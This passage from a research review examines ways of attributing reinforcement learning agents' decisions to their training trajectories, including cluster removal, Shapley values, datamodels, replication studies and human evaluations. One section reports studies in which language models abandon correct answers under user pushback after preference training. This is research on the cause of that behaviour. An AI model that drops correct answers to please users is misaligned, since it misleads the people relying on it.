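The published grid results make it possible to estimate how much each change mattered. Dividing the average loss in action value by the share of states where the action changed gives the loss per changed square. Deshmukh and colleagues did not report this figure, but it separates the clusters clearly:

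| Cluster removed | Squares where the action changes | Average loss on those squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.96 |

Each extra move lowers the agent's return by 0.1. Removing cluster 0 changes two actions, and each change lowers the return by an average of about a third of that amount, so the old and new routes were probably about equally good. Removing cluster 3 changes fewer actions than removing cluster 9, but each change lowers the return by over four times as much. An explanation that includes only whether the action changed would not show these differences.

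It is better to report the *margin* before and after the removal than to report only whether the action changed. The margin is the value of the chosen action minus that of its best rival. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) made a similar choice for image classifiers. They measured how far the correct class was ahead of the next best one, because recording only right and wrong answers leaves out the model's confidence.

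A choice can be important even when the margin is small. A delivery robot may give nearly equal values to passing a pedestrian closely and passing at a distance, because its reward doesn't include the pedestrian's comfort. The pedestrian may still want to know why the robot came so close.

### Why right and not up?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, call an answer to such a question a contrastive explanation. The alternative can completely change which data are relevant. This table gives the lead of right over two other actions in the original example:

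| Record | Lead over up | Lead over down |
|---|---|---|
| All three trajectories | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Without the fall into the lava | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Without the run from B to the goal | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Without the step from A to B | 0 | 0.50 |

The run from B does the most to explain why the agent goes right instead of up, and the fall is irrelevant. The fall matters most in explaining why it goes right instead of down, since it accounts for 0.50 of right's 0.70 lead over down. But no single removal makes the agent prefer down, because either the fall or the attraction of the goal is enough to keep it out of the lava. If we delete both the fall and the run, the value of right drops to −0.05 and the value of down rises to 0, so the agent prefers down.

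Deshmukh and colleagues select the cluster whose removal changes the action most, in either direction. Their rule doesn't take into account which alternative action a person is asking about. Suppose someone asks why a robot set a torque of 0.5 and not 0.3. If removing cluster 1 gives 0.9 and removing cluster 2 gives 0.3, the rule selects cluster 1, although only cluster 2 explains why the torque wasn't 0.3.

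An explanation can easily fix this by naming the new action along with the cluster, because every comparison answers some contrastive question. If the questioner has a particular alternative in mind, such as going up, the experimenter can consider only the explanation policies that choose it. If there are none, no single removal would have led the agent to go up.

An explanation that names a contrast isn't always easier to follow. Narayanan and colleagues gave people decision trees and asked them to predict an agent's moves in a maze. Some trees described the agent's full policy, and others described only how it differed from a policy the participants had memorised. When the two kinds of tree were the same size, the full descriptions generally worked better.

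### What it costs to test combinations

The most direct way to find redundant clusters is to remove them in pairs. Ten clusters form 45 pairs, so testing every pair and every single cluster takes 56 training runs, including the original. Doing each run ten times to average out chance brings the total to 560. Removing pairs still misses decisions that any one of three clusters would be enough to produce. Testing every combination of ten clusters would take 1,023 runs without repetitions, which might be feasible for a small grid but not for a large model.

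Removing more data also makes the coverage problem worse. If the action changes only after an experimenter deletes two clusters out of ten, the two may have been redundant with each other, or the policy may have had too little data left in that region. Removing random sets of the same size helps distinguish these explanations.

Shapley values need even more combinations. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed a method called Data Shapley, which uses them to value training data so that people can be paid fairly for it. They set three conditions. Data that never change the score should have no value, two sources that always change the score by the same amount should have equal value, and if the score is a sum of several scores, a source's value should be the sum of its values for each one.

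Leave-one-out effects meet all three of these conditions, contrary to the claim that only Shapley values do. They fail a different condition, efficiency, which requires the values of all the sources to add up to the value of the whole dataset. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) includes efficiency among the conditions that single out the Shapley value. Efficiency is essential for dividing a payment, but it is less clear why an explanation should need it. The leave-one-out effect is more useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen without a cluster, even if the effects add up to 0 or 2.

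Ghorbani and Zou's method also works for whole groups of data. They valued each of 22 British health centres by how much its records helped to predict disease. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full data, but in Nottingham, people with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. A developer could investigate a cluster of trajectories with a negative value in the same way.

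Calculating exact Shapley values is #P-hard in general, according to *Local Shapley* (2026), so no known method is fast enough for every large case. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, add one source at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop early when more data would make little difference. For ten clusters, 100 orders could take 1,000 runs, about as many as testing every combination. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls such repeated retraining impractical for models of modern size.

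Shapley values are also harder to interpret for policies, because about half of their weight comes from datasets with fewer than half of the other clusters. A robot trained on one or two clusters out of ten may hardly be able to stand. Its action in a given state is largely extrapolation, yet it counts towards the explanation of a competent agent's decision.

High scores can also mislead when used to choose examples to show people. In one of Bai and Zhi's experiments, the ten images with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 of ten classes on average. Ten images chosen one at a time, each for what it added to those already chosen, covered 9.7. Likewise, the three highest-scoring trajectories used to explain a decision may all show the same behaviour.

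Regression makes better use of each training run. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on many random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

The weight θ<sub>i</sub> is the estimated effect of including example i. The formula is called a *datamodel*. Researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training them all on a single processor would have taken about two months.

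The datamodels predicted the results of training on new random halves almost perfectly. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of images instead, the predicted and actual effects still had a correlation of 0.96. They also used the weights to look for the smallest set of images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given photograph. For a fifth of the photographs they tested, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 images would be enough. When they retrained without the set found for each photograph, the network misclassified that photograph in over 90% of cases.

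The same design could work for ten clusters with far fewer runs. In 100 runs, each on a random half of the clusters, each cluster is present about 50 times and absent about 50 times. Removing one cluster at a time, with ten repetitions, takes 110 runs but compares only ten policies with ten others for each cluster.

However, a linear formula, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the case where either of two clusters is enough from the case where both are necessary. It gives each cluster a weight of one half in both cases. Adding a term for the pair solves this. With x and y equal to 1 when a cluster is present and 0 when it is absent, the score is x + y − xy if either is enough and xy if both are necessary, so the xy term is negative in the first case and positive in the second. Ten clusters have 45 such terms, so fitting the formula again takes at least 56 runs.

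The results also depend on how much data each run keeps. Ilyas and colleagues tried subsets of 10, 20, 50 and 75%, and found that each size gave better predictions for some removals and worse ones for others. To explain an agent trained on all the data, it seems sensible to keep most of the clusters in each run, even though each cluster is then left out less often and its effect is harder to measure.

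### When no small group is responsible

All these methods look for particular data that caused the difference, but such data may not exist. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example from language models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which studies why a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. They tested the open model OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions, with eleven objections such as "Are you sure?". The model gave in 12% of the time before a training stage called direct preference optimisation, and 32% afterwards. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and becomes more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one.

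Blank and colleagues searched the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs for conversations in which a user corrects the model on a fact. They found only 11, none of them sycophantic. Chosen responses did not agree with the user more often than rejected ones did. When only one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The researchers then ranked the pairs with an attribution method that had worked well for a different unwanted behaviour. Filtering out the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy.

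The failed filter alone doesn't prove that the cause is spread out. About 75,000 random pairs from one half of the dataset were enough to produce the full effect, so even a perfect filter might have left many harmful pairs behind. Stronger evidence is that, at the model's usual settings, training on the 25,000 pairs that a second method rated most sycophantic had no more effect than training on 25,000 random pairs. That method did find influential pairs in another dataset.

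The cause appears to be a difference between the two models that wrote the responses in that half of the dataset. A large model wrote all the chosen responses and a small one wrote all the rejected responses, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the trained model's sycophancy fell from 35% to 0.6%. The texts were the same in both cases, so a loss of coverage can't explain the change.

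When a behaviour appears throughout a dataset, removing one cluster at a time would probably show no effect. This could happen with a driving agent if all its recordings came from one person who always keeps well away from parked cars. Any nine clusters out of ten would be enough to learn the habit, so the experimenter would have to change something about the whole dataset, such as the driver. By contrast, Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the planted behaviour in a limited set of rollouts, so removing them could reveal the cause.

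The cause may also be spread over several stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open models, including OLMo 3 7B. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers in 60.5% of cases before this stage and 63.8% after it, a far smaller rise than Blank and colleagues found.

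The studies used different tests, which may explain much of their disagreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, with a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals. A model that already gives in to such rebuttals most of the time has less room to get worse. Both studies found that the sycophancy of another model, Tülu 3, fell slightly during preference training. Experimenters who alter only the preference data can't detect what a model learned before preference training.

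Preference data need not be like this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human preferences and finds pressure to agree with the user in some parts of the data but not others, depending on the subject and whether the user was right. Removing particular groups of examples might have more effect in such data.

### What a valid attribution asserts

Rege argues that an attribution is incomplete until it specifies what the experimenter altered, what happened to the data collected afterwards, and which result they measured. Offline training involves no later data collection, but the attribution should also state which other data remained and what the agent did instead. A complete one might read: "Trained on the full dataset, this algorithm produces policies that go right at A in 90% of runs. Trained without cluster 3 but with all the others, it produces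 policies that go up in 70% of runs."

A changed action after removal is evidence about a training procedure and its output. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about datamodels, which describe the whole range of models an algorithm can produce rather than one particular model. Deshmukh and colleagues go further by positing that the set of trajectories they are looking for "contains specific behaviors and respective feedback" that train the agent to decide as it does. That may often be true, but a changed action is not enough to establish it.

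The attribution also doesn't describe how the agent reaches its decision. Suppose an agent sees a picture of the grid, and in every recording the goal is a green square at the right-hand edge. Depending on the training run, the agent may learn to head for anything green or for the right-hand edge. Either agent would have learned to go right from the recordings of successful runs, and would probably stop going right if retrained without them. To tell which agent we have, we would need to move the green square to the left and see where that same agent goes, without retraining it.

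## Repetitions of the original study and tests with people

In 2024, two teams repeated the work of Deshmukh and colleagues. Both had the original code only for the grid environment, so they rebuilt the others from the paper's description. Both also tested the explanations on people.

### Four claims in five environments

In *"Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories": A Reproducibility Study*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) identified four claims in the original paper and checked each separately. They rebuilt the Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout experiments and added one on Q*Bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes.

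| Claim | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the initial state value | Grid, Seaquest, Breakout | HalfCheetah, Q*Bert |
| Each cluster shows a recognisable behaviour | Grid | Seaquest, HalfCheetah |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Grid | The other environments |
| People correctly identify the attributed trajectories | | Not fully supported |

The claim about initial state values held up best, but it has the least to do with explanation. An agent trained on less data will often perform worse whichever trajectories are missing, so a lower value doesn't show that the removed cluster was special. The method could also work well if the claim were false, because removing a few bad trajectories can change a decision and improve the agent.

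Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with five random seeds on the grid and in Seaquest, so they could report the spread of their values, which the original tables lack. Measurements on the grid must be very precise, because most of the original study's explanation policies were within 0.0015 of the original policy. With five runs of each kind, an ordinary t-test would detect a difference that small only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 0.001 or less.

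They also looked for a correlation between initial state value and attribution. If the agent most needs the clusters that receive the most attributions, removing them should lower the value most, so the correlation should be negative. The correlation calculated from the original tables is −0.56 on the grid, −0.12 in HalfCheetah and +0.70 in Seaquest. In Seaquest, the agent apparently least needs the clusters that receive the most attributions.

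The claim about recognisable behaviours is harder to check because someone has to look at the recordings and decide what they have in common. In their conference slides, Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that they could identify similar behaviours but that reproducing them "was not assured". They confirmed the claim on the grid but couldn't validate it for Seaquest or HalfCheetah. Without recognisable behaviours, the explanations are harder to understand, though not necessarily wrong. If removing a cluster reliably changes an action, the action depends on that cluster even if nobody can say what its recordings have in common. But without that description, the explanation is not much use to a developer.

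Deshmukh and colleagues supported their claim that distant trajectories influence an agent's decisions with a few pictures, such as one of the decision to go right in cell (1,1). Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered this weak evidence and added an experiment that measured distances on an 11 by 11 grid. Distant trajectories almost certainly do have an influence, since values travel backwards from the goal in any algorithm of this kind. But distances alone don't show whether the method finds the right distant trajectories. Two squares picked at random on an open 11 by 11 grid are 7.3 moves apart on average, so a method that chose trajectories at random would also pick many distant ones. To test the method, we would need to compare the distances with those for randomly chosen clusters, or retrain with only the distant trajectories removed.

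It also makes sense that the support for this claim came only from the grid, where we can count the moves between a state and a trajectory. Two Seaquest screens have no obvious distance between them, so it isn't clear what "distant" would mean there.

### Different clusters and encoders

Because the clusters depend on the encoder and the clustering algorithm, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a different encoder and replaced X-means with DBSCAN. DBSCAN finds points with many close neighbours and expands each cluster through the dense region around them. The user chooses how close and how many the neighbours must be, and the number of clusters follows from that.

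X-means puts every trajectory in a cluster, while DBSCAN labels isolated ones as noise. If the experimenter removes only the clusters, the noise stays in every complementary dataset, and no decision can be attributed to it. This could miss an important explanation. If an agent fell into the lava in just one of its 60 recordings, DBSCAN might label that recording as noise, even if it is the reason the agent avoids the lava. One remedy is to treat all the noise as an extra cluster and train one more policy without it.

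A developer needs to know whether a decision is attributed to the same trajectories with both algorithms. Testing this would be more useful than checking that both lead to recognisable behaviours, although that would be encouraging too. Suppose that X-means leads to a cluster of six trajectories and DBSCAN to a cluster of nine, and that five trajectories are in both. The two clusters contain ten different trajectories in total, so they overlap by 50%. Nine trajectories drawn at random from the 60 would be expected to share only about one with the first cluster, so an overlap of five would be good evidence that the attribution doesn't depend much on the algorithm.

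Feng and colleagues also tried another way of clustering. They report that their additional experiments, like their reproduction, confirm that the method is effective.

### Why the verdicts differ

Feng and colleagues tested the grid, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, and concluded that the method works. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the same three environments and two more. The grid was the only one where they could confirm all of the first three claims. The two extra games can't explain the disagreement, because the second team found no support for the claims about clusters and distant trajectories in Seaquest or HalfCheetah.

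The verdicts differ partly because they answer different questions. One is the broad question of whether the method is effective, and someone who rebuilds the procedure and gets sensible-looking attributions may reasonably say yes. However, the attribution rule always returns a cluster, so the procedure will produce an explanation in any environment. Checking each claim in each environment is stricter, because a good result on the grid can't make up for a poor one in HalfCheetah.

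The two teams may also disagree less than it seems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the influence of distant trajectories as weakly supported by the original evidence but reproducible, and they count their mixed results on initial state values as overall support for the original claim. If they had reported only these overall judgements, their report would have sounded almost as positive as that of Feng and colleagues.

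Some of the rest could be due to each team having to reconstruct missing code separately and fill gaps in the original description, such as the softmax temperature. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in social science by asking 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams that received the original code confirmed 95.7% of the results, judged by their sign and statistical significance. Those that received only a description of the methods and results confirmed 89.3%, so their failure rate was about two and a half times as high. Reinforcement learning should be harder to reproduce from a description, because a small difference in the setup can change the course of training.

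Others have built on the method despite the mixed results. Rishav and colleagues tried to improve the groups in 2025, and Rajapakse and colleagues extended the approach to agents with several objectives in 2026. The 2026 study uses HalfCheetah as one of its three robots, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues had found neither lower values nor recognisable clusters there.

### Can people pick the attributed trajectory?

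Deshmukh and colleagues tested their explanations on ten people who understood the grid world well. Participants saw a decision, such as going right in cell (1,1), together with four trajectories. The method had attributed the decision to two of them, the third was chosen at random, and the fourth came from a different cluster. Participants first picked the trajectory that best explained the decision. In a separate task, they picked every trajectory they considered relevant.

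Participants chose one of the attributed trajectories as the best explanation 70% of the time, averaged over three such questions. Guessing would give 50%, because two of the four options were attributed. If all ten people answered all three questions, 70% means 21 of 30 answers. Guessing would produce at least that many about 2% of the time, provided the answers were independent. They probably weren't, because everyone saw the same few trajectories. If one question included an obviously irrelevant alternative, most participants would have avoided it for the same reason. Fixing this would take more questions, not just more participants.

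The other task suggests that a single popular trajectory may explain much of the first task's result. On average, nine of the ten participants considered one of the attributed trajectories relevant, but they rated the other no better than a random one. If 60% of the answers in the first task went to the popular trajectory and the other three shared the rest equally, the attributed pair would receive 73%, even though people chose its second trajectory no more often than either of the two outside the pair.

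Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 participants, who chose an attributed trajectory about 72.5% of the time (the slides give around 63%). Although this is close to the original result, they concluded that the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories. Their conclusion seems right, because getting a similar percentage shows that the result is reasonably stable but doesn't make the experiment a better test of the claim.

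### Why agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what led to the decision and *plausible* if people find it convincing. The human studies measured plausibility.

The participants knew the rules of the grid but not how this particular agent had learned. A second agent, trained on different data, could also go right in cell (1,1) but for a different reason. Participants choosing from the same four trajectories would give the same answers for both agents, because they would see the same cell and the same action. We therefore can't use their answers to determine which trajectories either agent depends on.

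A faithful explanation may do badly in such a test. Suppose a faulty sensor recorded a reward of +1 whenever the agent bumped into a certain wall on the right, and the agent goes right because of those recordings. A good attribution method would identify those recordings, which is what a developer needs. But participants who know that walls give no reward would probably choose a run to the goal instead, and the correct explanation would count as a failure.

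An unfaithful method can also do well in tests with people. We could search the data for a trajectory that passes through cell (1,1), goes right there and reaches the goal. This search requires no retraining and we would learn nothing about the agent from it, but many people would find the trajectory a good explanation. The original method has a very similar step, since it chooses the three trajectories it displays by matching them with the situation. High agreement may therefore come more from the matching than from the retraining.

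Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% of answers as mistakes by the participants. On their project page, they likewise say that people were wrong about what influenced the agent 30% of the time, and conclude that this is why attribution tools are needed. This assumes that the attributions are correct, which the study would have to establish. They also treat the 70% as evidence that human understanding aligns well with the real causes. On this reading, no result could have counted against the method, because agreement would show that the explanations make sense and disagreement would show that people need them.

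An experimenter could test this by removing the trajectories that the participants chose, retraining the agent several times, and doing the same separately for the trajectories to which the method attributed the action. If removing the participants' trajectories changed the action more often, those trajectories would explain it better than the ones from the method.

### Explanations in more complex environments

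The original study tested people only on the grid, where a trajectory is a short path that is easy to follow. Feng and colleagues expanded the human study and found that people had more trouble interpreting the explanations in more complex environments.

One of the original Seaquest examples shows how this can happen. The submarine moves left, and the explanation is three recordings, each shown as six sampled frames with the action taken in each. In the caption, Deshmukh and colleagues explain that the submarine is turning to face enemies coming from the left. Of the 18 actions shown, ten include a move left, such as up and left while firing, but six go right, two only fire, and none is simply "left". Someone who has read the caption can see the pattern, but without it the recordings could be about many other things, such as avoiding a collision or picking up a diver.

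HalfCheetah is even harder, because its action is a list of six torques. Deshmukh and colleagues call this an interesting use of their method, because it explains complicated torques by something simple, the robot getting up from the floor. That is a fair point, but their study didn't test it. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that recordings of complex behaviour can need explaining too.

### Can people predict what the agent will do?

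Asking people to predict the agent's behaviour is a more demanding test, because their answers can be checked against what the agent does. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, using a simple agent in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach the goal from one room but usually failed if it started in another.

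Participants watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw randomly chosen runs from the usual room. Another saw runs that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. The third saw runs in which a separate program took the agent to an unusual place and then let it continue by itself.

Participants then had to recognise the agent's behaviour from a new starting room by choosing among three videos. One showed the agent, one showed a policy that always succeeded, and one showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. Other participants had to predict whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given position.

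| Videos shown beforehand | Recognised the agent | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Moments of greatest certainty | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from unusual places | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

In the recognition task, people did significantly better with the videos from unusual places than with the others, but still hardly better than guessing. In the prediction task, the differences between the groups were not significant. Each group had only ten participants.

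Even the 69% may be lower than the score someone would get by always predicting failure. Each of the task's two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and participants answered questions about all four. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, always predicting failure would have been right 75% of the time.

The 4% result is the most striking because these participants had seen genuine runs of the agent and still did far worse than chance. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Most of the runs these participants had seen were successful, so they probably expected the agent to succeed in the new room too.

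The same could happen with attributed trajectories. Someone who asks why an agent goes right and sees three recordings that end at the goal may conclude that the agent can reach the goal from anywhere. That conclusion could be wrong even if the attribution is faithful for that one decision.

People did much better in the study by Narayanan and colleagues, which compared full decision trees with trees that showed only the differences from a memorised policy. The 51 participants included in the analysis generally predicted the agent's next move correctly with both kinds of tree, so the researchers mainly compared how long people took. When the tree of differences was large, with nine or ten endpoints, people were significantly faster with the full tree, whether it was large or small. Trees of differences were never significantly better on any measure, even when they were much smaller than the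 full ones.

Participants' accuracy was high because the trees matched the agent's policy in over 99% of states and stayed on the screen, so participants could look up the answer. Some people still had difficulty reading the trees, and 36 of the 87 recruited were excluded because they failed the practice questions twice. The study is a good test of how easily people can use a correct description of a policy, but it doesn't measure how well they would learn a policy from examples.

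Attributed trajectories are more like the videos in the study by Frost and colleagues. They are examples, and people have to work out what the agent learned from them. They also come from the training data, so they may not show the agent itself. The recordings on the original grid, for example, came from other agents. Predicting an agent's behaviour from attributed trajectories could therefore be harder than predicting it from videos of its own runs.

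### A better test for trajectory explanations

Deshmukh et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. asked people to recognise trajectories, not to predict actions. A prediction study could use the same materials. One group would see trajectories from the attributed cluster, and the other would see trajectories from a random cluster, selected with the same matching step so that they look equally relevant. Both groups would then predict what the agent does in new states. If the first group did no better, the attributions would have added nothing to what people can learn from relevant-looking examples.

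Such a study needs far more than ten people. With one question per person, it would need about 93 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% correct. Asking each person several questions would reduce this number, though not in proportion, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

An attribution implies that the agent would act differently if it were retrained without certain data. Asking people what the agent would do after such retraining is therefore a more direct test than asking them to predict new actions. The explanation policies provide the correct answers without extra work. A developer who could answer such questions well would know which recordings to change to alter the agent's behaviour.

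People need to understand how two policies differ, and researchers have begun to study this separately. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares kinds of demonstrations that could help people judge how an agent has changed after they gave it feedback. Narayanan and colleagues also mention a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir, in which people were better at choosing the better of two agents when they saw a summary contrasting the two than a separate summary of each. An original policy and an explanation policy would suit such a comparison. For a driving agent, the explanation could include videos of the original car and the car retrained without the cluster taking the same bend.
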